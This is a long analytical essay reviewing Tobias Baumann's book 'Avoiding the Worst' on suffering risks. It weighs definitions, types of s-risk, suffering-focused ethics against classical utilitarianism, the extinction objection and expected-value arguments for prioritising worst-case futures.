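# Tobias Baumann's "Avoiding the Worst" and the Case for Prioritizing S-Risks

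## The book and what it counts as an s-risk

*Avoiding the Worst: How to Prevent a Moral Catastrophe* is a 105-page book by Tobias Baumann, published in October 2022. Baumann co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group, with Magnus Vinding. The book is about s-risks (short for "suffering risks"), which are possible futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale, several orders of magnitude more than exists today. Baumann argues that preventing such futures should be a top priority and that people can usefully start on it now.

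In his announcement post, *New book on s-risks*, Baumann (2022) names "longtermist effective altruists" as the book's main readers. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-run future matter most. Baumann felt that this community somewhat neglected s-risks, and nobody had yet written a single comprehensive introduction to them. In an interview with Sentientism, he offered as proof of this neglect the fact that "just a random guy on the internet" had managed to write the first book on the topic.

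The book has eleven chapters in three parts. Part I explains what s-risks are. Part II considers whether we should focus on the long-term future, then on reducing suffering, and then on worst-case outcomes. It also has a chapter on cognitive biases. Part III covers what people can do, with chapters on risk factors, moral advocacy, politics, emerging technologies and long-term impact. The book's argument depends mostly on Part II, because someone who thinks we can't influence the far future, or that worst cases are too unlikely to bother with, has little use for Part III.

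The book takes some values as premises. Mat Rozas, in a 2023 review of the book for the journal *Eidos*, identifies one as impartiality about time, the view that when someone lives is as morally arbitrary as where they live or which species they belong to. Another is that suffering counts equally whether it is experienced by a human, a hen or, if programs can be sentient, a computer program. Baumann (2017), in an introduction to s-risks, compares ignoring a mind because of the material it runs on to ignoring an animal because of its species. Readers who think we owe more to humans, or to people alive now, will want to discount much of what follows.

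The book also relies on expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. By that measure, a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster a thousand times as bad as some present evil counts for ten times as much as the evil itself. Rozas names another assumption, that the far future will probably contain many more individuals than the present, if only because it is so much longer. This gives the far future great weight in expected value calculations.

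### The term and its threshold

The idea of s-risks predates the term. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011), Brian Tomasik argued that space colonisation would be more likely to increase total suffering than reduce it, even if human values guided the process. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor developed the concept in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), and credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term. They were responding to the established concept of existential risk (x-risk), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would destroy the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Althaus and Gloor objected that this definition puts an empty universe and a universe full of torment in the same category.

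Max Daniel presented the idea at a 2017 conference of effective altruists in Boston, in a talk the Center on Long-Term Risk later published as *S-risks*. He classified risks by scope, or how many individuals an event affects, and severity, or how bad it is for each of them. A fatal car crash ranks high on severity but very low on scope. S-risks rank at the top of both, and Daniel estimated that they would be roughly as bad for each victim as factory farming.

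Baumann's definition in the book closely follows Daniel's. He defines s-risks as scenarios with "severe suffering on an astronomical scale", far more than Earth has seen in its whole history (pp. 8–9, quoted in Knutsson 2025, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering, extinction*).

Baumann does not always use that standard. His *A typology of s-risks* (2018, revised 2022), which appears to be the text of the book's second chapter, requires several orders of magnitude more than *current* suffering. That looks like a lower bar, given how long animals have been suffering on Earth. In a 2017 footnote he was looser still, allowing that s-risks need not be many orders of magnitude larger than present-day sources of suffering. Althaus and Gloor measured against *expected future* suffering, which has the odd result that the worse we expect the future to be, the bigger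 a catastrophe has to be to qualify.

Baumann explicitly says that factory farming, though vast, is too small to count as an s-risk. This is partly because factory farming is one component of current suffering, so it cannot exceed current suffering a thousandfold.

Factory farming is nonetheless the example Baumann relies on most, because of how it arose. Industrial methods allowed farmers to raise huge numbers of animals at low cost, and the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat happened to involve miserable conditions. Most people who buy the meat do not approve of the suffering, but they do not object strongly enough to give up meat. Baumann concludes that technological capacity and indifference are enough for a moral catastrophe, even without malice. The same process could produce an s-risk if it involved other useful, numerous and voiceless beings whose owners had much more powerful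 technology.

This shows that the mechanism is real, but it is weaker evidence that the mechanism will scale. Technology can also undo the harm. Baumann himself mentions cultured meat, which could make animal farming obsolete. He also considers whether human expansion has reduced animal suffering overall by shrinking the habitats in which wild animals suffer. He sets this aside because the effect is purely incidental and so is little guide to the effects of future technology. This reply is rather weak, because the suffering on farms is incidental too.

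### Extinction and dystopia

In *S-risk FAQ*, Baumann (2017) uses four futures to distinguish s-risks from existential risks. An empty universe would be an existential catastrophe but not an s-risk, because it would contain no suffering. Uncontrolled AI could cause both. A flourishing civilisation might run "suffering subroutines", useful software similar enough to the pain-related parts of a brain that it feels pain. This would be an s-risk but not an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have reached its potential. The fourth future, a utopia, would be neither.

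Althaus and Gloor give a numerical version of the third case, in which an event creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10^35 happy ones. That is one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, a smaller proportion than one unhappy person among everyone now alive. They still count it as an s-risk because the label depends on the absolute amount of suffering rather than its proportion.

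Whether some s-risks fall outside existential risk depends on what counts as humanity's "potential". Daniel introduced s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, and Grey and Segerie (2025) do the same in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook. Baumann leaves the question open. If the potential worth having is a future free of severe suffering, every s-risk destroys it, but if a great civilisation could fulfil its potential while containing a good deal of suffering, some s-risks are not existential risks.

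Dystopias are easier to distinguish from s-risks because, as Rozas notes, not every dystopia contains astronomical amounts of suffering. Daniel's talk opens with an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a man breaks the will of an uploaded human mind by making her live through months of solitary confinement in a few seconds. Daniel points out that this scenario, though dystopian, is not an s-risk, and that the suffering would have to be many orders of magnitude greater to count as one.

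### Two routes to astronomical scale

The first route is space colonisation. Baumann notes that there are more stars in the observable universe than grains of sand on Earth, and a civilisation that settled even a small part of one galaxy could vastly increase the number of sentient beings, along with any suffering they experience.

The other route, which does not require space travel, is artificial sentience, the capacity of an artificial mind to have experiences, including suffering. If computers can host such minds, making more of them could be very cheap and very profitable. Rozas gives the example of scientific fields in which experiments on astronomical numbers of artificial beings prove the most reliable way to get accurate results.

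This second route depends on artificial sentience being possible, which philosophers have not settled. Baumann points out that several popular theories of consciousness allow it in principle. He also asks readers to imagine replacing the neurons of a living brain, one at a time, with chips that do exactly the same job. If the brain stops being sentient, at which chip does that happen? He claims only that we cannot rule artificial sentience out, and that this is enough for moral concern. He worries too that we would fail to notice it. We have no reliable way to detect sentience in systems very unlike human brains, and for thousands of years many philosophers and scientists failed to recognise it in animals.

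The two routes are independent, since carrying wild animals to other planets would not require artificial minds. According to Knutsson, both involve the ability to create vast numbers of new beings. If the population were fixed, the total misery would be limited by comparison, even if lives were horrible and very long.

### Three types of s-risk

Baumann sorts s-risks by the mechanism that produces the suffering. He presents his scenarios as informed guesses and deliberately keeps each one brief, because a vivid example tends to seem more representative than it is. He thinks all of them together might cover only a small fraction of possible s-risks.

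Incidental s-risks are by-products of some other aim. The agents responsible either do not care about the suffering, or would prefer a painless method but will not make the sacrifices it requires. One source is economic production. Animals evolved to feel pain, which suggests that penalties may help a mind to learn. Developers might therefore train artificial learners with negative signals as well as rewards, and sufficiently complex learners might suffer from them. A second source is the search for information. An advanced AI might simulate people to study human psychology or to predict what another agent will do, and the simulated people might be sentient. Bostrom calls this "mindcrime". A third source is entertainment. Crowds have enjoyed gladiator fights and public executions, and many people now enjoy violent games and films. The violence in these is fictional, but it would have real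 victims if the characters could feel.

Agential s-risks arise when someone inflicts harm deliberately. Baumann starts with sadism. He hopes it will stay rare, and laws and social pressure may hold it in check, but new technology could multiply the damage one sadist can do. Another motive is hatred between groups. People divide the world into an ingroup and an outgroup, and in extreme cases want to hurt the outgroup as much as they can. A third motive is retribution, and the cruelty of many past and present penal systems gives some idea of how far people will go when they believe the victim deserves it. Finally, one side in an escalating conflict might threaten to bring about a terrible outcome to make the other give in.

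Threats fit the category less well than the rest. Someone who makes a threat wants the other side to yield, and may not want anyone to suffer. For this reason, Daniel treats conflict and evil intent as separate routes to s-risks, and says that competing agents can cause suffering even if all of them dislike it. Harmful experiments also blur the boundary, since Baumann classifies them as incidental even though an experiment designed to study pain has to cause pain. His categories work better as a list of mechanisms to look out for than as a strict division by motive.

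Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. Wild animals make up the vast majority of sentient beings on Earth, and they suffer from hunger, disease, injury and predation. If similar suffering were common on many planets, or eventually spread through the cosmos by itself, that would be a natural s-risk. If humans spread it, for instance by making other planets habitable and stocking them with wildlife, Baumann would call the s-risk incidental. He concedes that "risk" is an awkward word for suffering that may already be going on, and says the risk in that case is that we fail to do what we could about it.

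Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than the others for two reasons. Nobody has observed alien life, so the evidence does not suggest that anything like wild-animal suffering is common in the universe. He also sees little reason to expect a new natural source of astronomical suffering to appear. The first reason seems weaker than the second, because animals do not send signals into space, so a galaxy with plenty of wildlife and no civilisations might look much like ours does from Earth.

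Two further distinctions apply to all three types. Known s-risks are those we can already conceive of, and unknown s-risks are those we cannot, much as no medieval scholar could have anticipated the atomic bomb. Influenceable s-risks are those somebody could in principle prevent, however hard that might be in practice, and Baumann wants all effort to go to these. In his view, suffering in regions that the expansion of the universe has put out of reach is lamentable but not worth our attention. He adds in a footnote, however, that under some decision theories we could affect even those regions if the decisions made there correlate with ours.

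### Two objections to the definition

Rozas likes the book and agrees with most of it, but he thinks its definition of s-risks needs improvement. He objects that the threshold is arbitrary. A finger that hurts tomorrow morning is clearly not an s-risk and suffering throughout the galaxy clearly is, but nobody can say where the line falls between them. He also finds the definition too restrictive because it excludes the rise of industrial animal farming, and would rather define s-risks as possible futures that may bring about "substantial amounts of suffering".

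Rozas is right that the threshold has no moral significance in itself. In an expected-value calculation, a future just below it matters almost exactly as much as one just above it. But his replacement, "substantial", is at least as vague as "astronomical", and it would include wars, famines and most of the serious problems people already work on. Baumann needs a category of unprecedented size because he thinks size is the reason to prioritize these futures. Rozas also wants a lower threshold so that people who refuse to base their priorities on tiny probabilities of enormous disasters can work on smaller, likelier ones.

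The second complaint is about counting total suffering. Rozas imagines that we fill the universe with beings whose lives are amazing except for a few minutes of a very mild unpleasant sensation. With enough of these beings, the total suffering is astronomical, so this wonderful future counts as a very serious s-risk.

The example fails against the wording that Knutsson quotes from the book, because Baumann requires *severe* suffering there. A few minutes of mild discomfort are not severe, no matter how many beings experience them. Rozas omits "severe" when he restates the definition, which is understandable because Baumann often omits it too. In the 2017 FAQ, Baumann mentions only suffering on an astronomical scale, and the threshold in the typology compares only total amounts of suffering.

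The difficulty returns if almost everyone in Rozas's universe is entirely happy but one being in every ten billion lives in torment. This is close to the case of Althaus and Gloor, and with a large enough population it fully meets the book's definition. Knutsson confirms that writers on s-risks generally include mixed futures of this kind, as long as they contain vast amounts of severe suffering. The alternatives that Rozas considers also have trouble here, and he grants that each has unpalatable implications. One is to look at average well-being, which the tormented minority would hardly change. Another is to minimise the number of lives in which the bad outweighs the good, which would cover this case but overlook agony within lives that are good on the whole. Whether this s-risk is also a bad future overall depends on whether the majority's happiness can make up for the torment of the rest.

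## Whether reducing suffering should come before other long-term goals

In the fourth chapter of his book, Baumann asks whether we should focus on reducing suffering. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) splits this into a moral question and an empirical one. The moral question is how much weight suffering deserves compared with goals such as human survival or a utopian future. The empirical question is how effectively we can reduce suffering compared with achieving those other goals.

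### Versions of the premise

Suffering-focused ethics is the family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness or other goods. These views differ widely in how strong that priority is.

On the most extreme version of suffering-focused ethics, only suffering counts. In an introduction to the subject, Knutsson and Vinding say that nothing is missing from empty space, and that since it has no flaws, adding something to it could not improve it. Likewise, they think a life can be more or less flawed, but at best it is flawless. Pleasure exists, but it cannot make a life better than that. They find this view plausible, although they say their other views do not depend on it.

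On lexical views, happiness can be good, but reducing suffering always comes first. The name refers to dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same. A more restricted lexical view gives this priority only to severe suffering, so that no amount of happiness can make up for some kinds of agony. In support of this view, Knutsson and Vinding appeal to the victims, some of whom judge that nothing could compensate for their suffering, while others, such as animals, cannot agree to it at all. Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, imagines walking past a house in which someone is enduring torturous pain. If we could help at no risk to ourselves, hardly anything could seem more important. The example conveys the urgency of helping, but it does not compare the pain with an enormous amount of happiness, which is the comparison needed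 to support a lexical view.

A weaker view gives suffering extra weight, so that preventing one unit of suffering might matter as much as creating ten units of happiness. The main argument is again urgency, because starvation is an emergency and a contented person's lack of further happiness is not. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord traces the modern idea to Karl Popper, who wrote in 1945 that suffering makes "a direct moral appeal" for help and that happiness makes no similar appeal.

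According to the asymmetry in population ethics, the fact that a life would be miserable is a reason not to create it, but the fact that a life would be happy is no comparable reason to create it, because nobody misses out if it never exists. In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2023) describes how he came to think along these lines. He used to be a classical utilitarian, someone who wants to maximize happiness minus suffering. He reasoned that death is bad and means less happy life, so failing to create a happy life must be just as bad. He now thinks that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated wishes it involves, neither of which applies to someone who never exists. A drawback of this view is that the happy years a person loses by dying matter only to the extent that the person wanted them.

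The asymmetry is also hard to state consistently. Suppose that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, whether that person is fairly happy or very happy. The two results would then seem equally good, yet the one with the very happy person is plainly better.

### How much priority Baumann needs

Baumann endorses only a moderate version of the premise. He notes that many moderate views allow happiness to outweigh suffering in principle, but differ over how much happiness that takes. He adds that accepting the asymmetry, or merely finding it more credible than rival views, could be enough for a longtermist to focus on s-risks.

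Accepting the asymmetry seems to be enough to justify putting suffering reduction first. Much of the appeal of a vast flourishing future lies in the happiness of people who do not exist yet, and the asymmetry removes most of the reason to create them but not the reason to prevent miserable lives. Merely finding the asymmetry more credible than rival views is a weaker justification. Someone who gives it 40% credence and classical utilitarianism 30% still thinks there is a 30% chance that a vast happy future would be enormously valuable, and needs some way to account for that.

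Pessimism about the future can be a reason to prioritize reducing suffering, even for people who give happiness and suffering equal weight. If a large-scale moral catastrophe is likely, preventing harm may do the most good. Baumann thinks we should compare the suffering that extra resources could prevent with the happiness they could create, rather than the total amounts of each that the future will contain. Reducing suffering might be the best way to improve the future even if the future will be good overall.

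Ord rejects every moral version of the priority but accepts something close to this. He finds it perfectly reasonable for a classical utilitarian to think relieving suffering is more effective in many common cases. But Baumann needs this to hold for the far future, where we have much less evidence about what works.

According to Rozas, the book also argues that total utilitarians have reason to care about s-risks because any plausible view must be concerned about suffering. This is true, but it does not justify putting s-risks first. Baumann concedes in the essay that some other goals are arguably just as uncontroversial.

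### Can happiness outweigh suffering?

Ord argues separately against each version of the view, from strong to weak. Against the claim that only suffering counts, he imagines a utopia that is about to lose nearly all its joy. Its inhabitants would not suffer, but they would be left with muzak and potatoes. If only suffering counts, we have no reason to prevent this loss.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), Vinding replies that talk of threats and losses leads us to imagine disappointed people, whom the example rules out. He says we should instead start from nothing and ask whether to create a blissful world or an untroubled one. He doubts that choosing the untroubled world would then be wrong. This is a fair correction, but people who think that only suffering counts must go further and deny that bliss can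 even break a tie.

Ord next argues against giving lexical priority to all suffering, however slight. He imagines someone in utopia who pricks a thumb on a thorn while smelling a rose, and finds the scent well worth the pain. Lexical priority would require us to give up all the joy in the utopia to prevent that prick. Vinding answers that the moment of pain is itself a victim, and that pleasure at another moment does not obviously outweigh it. This reply fits poorly with his and Knutsson's appeal to the victim's own judgement, because the person who was pricked thinks the scent was worth it.

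Giving priority only to severe suffering avoids the thorn objection but raises a more technical problem. Ord lines up levels of pain from extreme agony down to a pinprick, each barely distinguishable from the next. If each level is only finitely many times as bad as the one below it, then a million people in agony are only finitely many times as bad as one pinprick. Some amount of happiness, perhaps one happy year, can outweigh a pinprick, so a large enough amount can outweigh the agony. Ord argues that to avoid this conclusion, we have to accept a strange jump somewhere, for example between two almost identical levels of pain.

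Vinding objects that Ord treats badness as something we can measure with ordinary numbers and add up, which lexical views deny. We can hold that agony is worse than any number of pinpricks without calling it "infinitely worse", and the threshold need not be sharp. Vinding is right about Ord's assumption, but the problem can be stated without numbers. Suppose we move from agony to pinpricks in small steps, and at every step enough cases of the milder pain would be at least as bad as the slightly worse pain. Then enough pinpricks would be at least as bad as the agony. Defenders of a lexical view have to deny the premise for at least one step, though they can say it is vague which one.

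Baumann's moderate position is closer to the view that suffering has extra weight. Ord objects that this weight has no clear meaning, because happiness and suffering share no natural unit. If we define the units by moral importance, a unit of each counts the same by definition, and we are back to classical utilitarianism. If we define them by their effect on a person's wellbeing, the extra weight can require us to act against everyone's interests. Suppose everybody wants to accept 5 units of suffering in return for 10 units of happiness. If suffering counts more than twice as much as happiness, we ought to stop them, even though this would leave everyone worse off.

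One solution is to give suffering extra weight only when one being suffers and another benefits. People can then accept pain for the sake of their own goals, but not on a stranger's behalf. Popper hinted at this restriction when he singled out the case of weighing one man's pain against another man's pleasure. The restricted principle also applies to s-risks, because the victims of a future equivalent of factory farming would get little or nothing in return for their suffering.

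Vinding complains that people who believe happiness can outweigh suffering rarely explain what this outweighing consists of or what justifies it. He cites Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a near-perfect city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a basement. Some citizens cannot accept this and leave. They may be objecting to the injustice of deliberately keeping the child there, and not to the idea that the city's happiness outweighs the child's suffering. But classical utilitarianism has far worse implications than Omelas, since it implies that creating any amount of extreme suffering would be a net benefit if this made enough very happy people even happier. Many readers will find this at least as hard to accept as anything in Ord's essay.

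Vinding also suspects we overestimate how good our lives are. He cites a pilot study in which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger contacted students on their phones at random times and asked whether they would relive the experience they had just had. On average, they said no 72% of the time. Metzinger admits the data are not significant. The question is also a poor test of suffering, because people may not want to relive a moment that was merely dull.

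### The extinction objection

In 1958, the philosopher R. N. Smart argued that anyone who wants only to minimize suffering should support destroying the world, even by violent means, because continued life would produce far more suffering than its destruction. Ord argues that this view also implies that if most lives contain more bad than good, it would be good, other things being equal, if people were murdered, and the best health service would typically save as few lives as possible.

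Knutsson and Vinding reply that this objection works only against a theory on which an act is right whenever no alternative would lead to less ill-being. Many suffering-focused views also include rights or rules against killing, or count death as a harm in itself. Classical utilitarianism has a similar problem, since it could require killing everyone painfully to make room for a happier population. This makes it harder to use the objection in favour of classical utilitarianism, though it does not make world destruction more acceptable.

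A practical worry remains even for moderates. If humanity died out and left no successors, it could not cause any s-risks, so people who care mainly about suffering might seem to have a reason to welcome extinction.

Suffering-focused longtermists nevertheless reject hastening human extinction. Violence would discredit their cause, and a failed attempt could leave behind a less stable civilisation that later settles space with worse values. They might also be wrong about ethics. Most people want humanity to survive, and groups with different values usually achieve more by cooperating than by sabotaging each other. They could cooperate on improving the political system and reducing malevolence, which Baumann considers good from many moral perspectives.

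Several of these reasons depend on consequences, so they would carry less weight if someone could cause extinction painlessly and with certainty. A rule against killing would still apply, which is a good reason for suffering-focused people to adopt one rather than rely on calculation alone.

How much effort should go into *preventing* extinction is a separate question. Some longtermists argue that preventing it should come first even for people who are unsure about ethics, because it keeps our options open. Wiser descendants could work out what matters and, if suffering-focused ethics turned out to be right, decide not to settle space. Suffering-focused critics reply that descendants who reflected so carefully would probably avoid most s-risks anyway, and that the danger lies in futures where such people never gain control. This reply weakens the argument but does not defeat it, because our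 descendants might also discover important considerations that we have missed.

Whether preventing extinction also reduces s-risks depends partly on the cause of extinction. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, points out in its 2022 profile of s-risks that an AI system could wipe out humanity and then continue to develop technology, leaving animals or digital minds to suffer. Preventing that kind of extinction could serve both goals. The effect of preventing a deadly pandemic is less clear, because doing so might reduce s-risks by keeping civilisation stable but would also make it more likely that humanity survives to settle space.

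### Do agents make good futures likelier?

Longtermists who are optimistic about the future have another reason to give s-risks lower priority. People want to be happy and try to avoid suffering, so very good futures may be much likelier than very bad ones. 80,000 Hours mentions this possibility in its profile and guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction. This is part of why it focuses more on extinction. Its website lists s-risks under "emerging priorities" rather than "core problems".

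Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, develops the idea further. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Likewise, people might reach a near-ideal future by aiming for it, even if very few possible futures are near-ideal. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill had estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. Arguments like this one led him to raise his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

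That is still low, because Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people will come to agree on what is good and then pursue it. Almost everyone values health and wealth today, but this is partly because both are useful for many purposes. The agreement could break down once technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims directly. Moral progress has also depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens, which humans slaughter at a rate of some 200 million a day, cannot do this, and people might design digital minds that never complain.

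These doubts resemble Baumann's, but they do not amount to his kind of pessimism, because a future worth 5% of the ideal could still be pleasant. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that improving the future deserves roughly as much priority as ensuring humanity's survival. This moves him closer to Baumann in practice, although he aims to achieve more of the potential good, not specifically to prevent suffering.

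Baumann agrees that few people want to cause harm for its own sake. He also accepts that new technology may make it easier for people to get what they want without causing suffering, and that the world has improved by many measures. But he considers this weak evidence about the far future, and less encouraging once we include animals. The 80,000 Hours profile adds, in his favor, that a flourishing future may require many things, such as justice and beauty as well as happiness, while widespread extreme suffering is enough to make a future bad on many moral views.

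The argument from what agents want gives a fairly strong reason to think that futures in which almost everyone is miserable are unlikely. It is much weaker for futures in which a powerful majority flourishes and causes suffering among beings it does not care about, because that majority would be getting what it aimed for. Estimates of how likely s-risks are therefore depend heavily on whether such mixed futures count. 80,000 Hours thinks the future will very likely contain some suffering, potentially vastly more than Earth has seen so far. Its low estimate applies only to outcomes worse than extinction.

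### An illustrative exchange rate

A simple calculation shows how the moral and empirical questions interact. The numbers are only illustrative, although Rozas reports 0.001 as the lowest probability that Baumann would give to an s-risk. Suppose that a flourishing future has a probability of 0.5 and would contain N units of happiness. An s-risk has a probability of 0.001 and would contain N units of suffering. The same effort could raise the first probability or lower the second by the same proportion, r. Let w be the number of units of happiness that one unit of suffering outweighs. The expected benefits are:

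- promoting the flourishing future: 0.5 × r × N
- preventing the s-risk: 0.001 × r × N × w

S-risk work takes priority only if w is greater than 500 (0.5 ÷ 0.001). The table shows how this threshold changes with the other assumptions.

| Probability of the s-risk | Effectiveness of s-risk work at the margin, relative to work on flourishing | S-risk work wins if w is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | equal | 500 |
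| 0.01 | equal | 50 |
| 0.01 | 100 times greater | 0.5 |

A classical utilitarian, for whom w is 1, should work on flourishing in the first two cases and on s-risks in the third. Someone who thinks suffering matters ten times as much as happiness should make the same choices. Giving suffering moderately more weight is therefore not enough to support Baumann's conclusion, which also requires s-risks to be fairly likely or work on them to be unusually effective.

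People with lexical views can largely ignore the table if the s-risk involves severe suffering, because no finite value of w represents what they believe. The same goes for people who accept the asymmetry and give no weight to creating happy lives. For everyone else, the answer depends on probabilities and on how much difference extra work makes, and nobody knows either to within a factor of ten.

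The assumption of equal proportions also matters greatly. A 1% change in a probability of 0.5 is half a percentage point, while a 1% change in a probability of 0.001 is only a thousandth of a percentage point. If the same effort moved both probabilities by the same number of percentage points, s-risk work would be the better choice whenever w was above 1.

Neglect is the main reason to think s-risk work might be more effective at the margin. In 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide were working explicitly on s-risks. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni (2023) agrees that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, but thinks neglect could make additional work on them especially valuable. The first people in a field can often pick the best opportunities. But a field can also be small because there is little anyone knows how to do, so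 neglect alone does not justify a factor of 100.

Public opinion is of limited help in choosing a value for w. Vinding cites surveys as evidence that some asymmetry between suffering and happiness is popular with the public. But people accept an asymmetry whether they give suffering twice the weight of happiness or 500 times the weight, and in the first row of the table only those who give it 500 times the weight would come close to choosing s-risk work.

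## Whether to concentrate on the worst futures

Someone who decides to reduce long-term suffering still has to choose which futures to work on. Baumann compares three. In a suffering-free future, advanced technology and better moral standards have ended severe suffering. In a status quo future, there is about as much suffering as now, because factory farms or something like them still exist and nobody does enough to help wild animals. In the third, an s-risk has come about.

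The worst-case focus is the claim that preventing the worst futures is the most effective way to reduce expected future suffering. On this view, preventing an s-risk matters more than turning the status quo into a suffering-free future, even though the s-risk is less likely. People who reject the claim entirely would work towards the suffering-free future instead. Baumann also describes a middle position of working on moderately bad futures or on measures that help in many futures.

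### How likely an s-risk is

In his 2017 introduction, Baumann gives three reasons for thinking the probability of an s-risk is not negligible. One is that s-risks could arise in many unrelated ways, including some that nobody has thought of. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* gives the example that discovering digital minds are impossible would do nothing to prevent industrial animal farming on a huge scale. If there were ten independent routes to an s-risk, each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one would be about 1%. But the routes are not fully independent, because nearly all require civilisation to survive and technology to keep advancing, and most also require powerful agents to be indifferent or hostile. The true total is therefore lower than this calculation suggests.

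Baumann's next reason is that the assumptions are all plausible. Technological progress will probably continue unless civilisation collapses, it will make vast suffering easier to create, and the people in power may not care enough to prevent it. He concedes in a footnote that advanced technology makes *everything* easier, so this proves nothing unless someone also has a motive. The assumptions must also all hold at once, which is less likely than any one of them holding. Even so, if three independent assumptions each had a probability of only 10%, the probability of all three holding would be 0.1%, the lower limit that Rozas attributes to Baumann.

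The last reason is historical precedent, mainly factory farming. Extremely low estimates are hard to defend because something structurally similar has already happened. But neither this precedent nor any existing data is enough to determine whether the right figure is 0.1 or 0.001.

### How much worse an s-risk would be

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much depends on scale. Suppose that the status quo future has a probability of 0.7 and contains 1 unit of suffering. An s-risk has a probability of 0.001 and contains S units. The same effort could cut either probability by the same proportion, r. The expected reductions in suffering are:

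- work on the status quo future: 0.7 × r
- work on the s-risk: 0.001 × S × r

The s-risk work is better if S is above 700. At S = 1,000, the comparison is 1 to 0.7, which is too close to mean much when the inputs are guesses. At S = 1,000,000, the s-risk work is about 1,400 times better. Baumann's definition of an s-risk allows both values, so it does not settle which work is better. He also concedes that s-risks might be far harder to reduce than smaller problems. At S = 1,000, s-risk work loses if it is half as effective as the alternative, but at S = 1,000,000 it could be a thousand times less effective and still win.

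Three futures are a crude summary of what might happen, and Baumann considers the whole range in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021), an essay on his website. He imagines ranking all possible futures by how much suffering they contain, then asks what share of expected suffering comes from, say, the worst 1%. If that share is more than half, most expected suffering comes from extreme outcomes.

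Baumann thinks the amount of future suffering may depend on many independent factors multiplied together, such as how much conflict there is and what values people hold. This would produce a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the amount follows a bell curve. Whether to concentrate on the worst futures then depends on σ, the standard deviation of that logarithm. The worst 1% of futures account for about 9% of expected suffering if σ = 1, 37% if σ = 2, and 75% if σ = 3.

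Baumann is not sure that the plausible range of suffering spans more than about six orders of magnitude. Whether this implies a fairly small σ depends on how much of the probability the range covers. If it covers 95%, σ is about 3.5 and the worst 1% of futures account for 88% of expected suffering. If it covers 99.99%, σ is about 1.8 and their share falls to 29%.

Since σ is unknown, Baumann looks at how people treat other harms. A small number of wars cause a large share of all war deaths, and natural disasters seem to follow a similar pattern, so it makes sense to concentrate on the severe ones. Police forces spend much, but not all, of their budget on the worst crimes. Hardly anybody prepares for an earthquake that kills half the population. Baumann concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. The comparison is not very persuasive,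 because people may neglect extreme disasters by mistake, and Baumann himself believes that people respond poorly to large numbers.

### Whether a bigger future dilutes our influence

The calculation above assumes that we can affect an enormous future as easily as a small one. Baumann's 2020 essay includes the objection that a future S times larger may also have S times as many people making decisions, so each of us would have only 1/S of the influence over it. The two effects would cancel, leaving 0.001 to compare with 0.7. Work on the status quo future would then be 700 times better, however large S is.

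Baumann replies that some generations have more influence than others. If the future is long, almost everyone who will ever make decisions will live after us, and we can influence them but not vice versa. He compares the present generation to a population bottleneck, a small group from which a large later population descends.

This is a good reason to doubt that dilution is complete, but it doesn't establish how much influence survives. Later generations can undo most of what we do, unless something locks it in. The table shows the expected gain from s-risk work under three assumptions, leaving out the common factor r. S-risk work is the better choice only if this gain exceeds 0.7.

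| S | No dilution | Influence shrinks with the square root of S | Full dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 32 | 0.001 |

Under the middle assumption, an s-risk has to be about half a million times worse than today to deserve priority. Baumann seems to accept a good deal of dilution, since he denies in a footnote to his 2017 introduction that the far future is many orders of magnitude more important than the present.

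Another reply seems at least as strong. Dilution depends on the number of decision-makers, while S depends on the number of victims and how badly they suffer. In a future version of factory farming, the victims would have no say, so their number could grow a thousandfold without adding any decision-makers. The objection works best against futures in which power is widely shared, but in some of the worst s-risks a few hold most of the power.

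According to Rozas, Baumann also appeals to neglectedness in the book, which he thinks makes pioneering efforts likely to be effective even if later agents undo some of them. The 2017 introduction explains that s-risks are neglected partly because the topic is abstract and partly because many longtermists prefer to pursue utopias. But Baumann's 2020 essay adds that if many people will work on s-risks later, the field is less neglected than it looks. These people can be expected to work on outcomes that are bad for everyone, but they are less likely to prevent outcomes that harm only animals or artificial minds, unless somebody persuades them to care. The argument from neglect is therefore strongest for outcomes of the second kind.

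### Tiny probabilities and fanaticism

Rozas complains that the book overlooks fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous outcome override every more likely consideration. If only expected value matters, any s-risk with a nonzero probability can become our top priority if it is bad enough. A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging shows why this is hard to accept. A stranger asks for $100 and promises to repay an infinite sum tomorrow. Handing over the money has the higher expected value, but it seems irrational.

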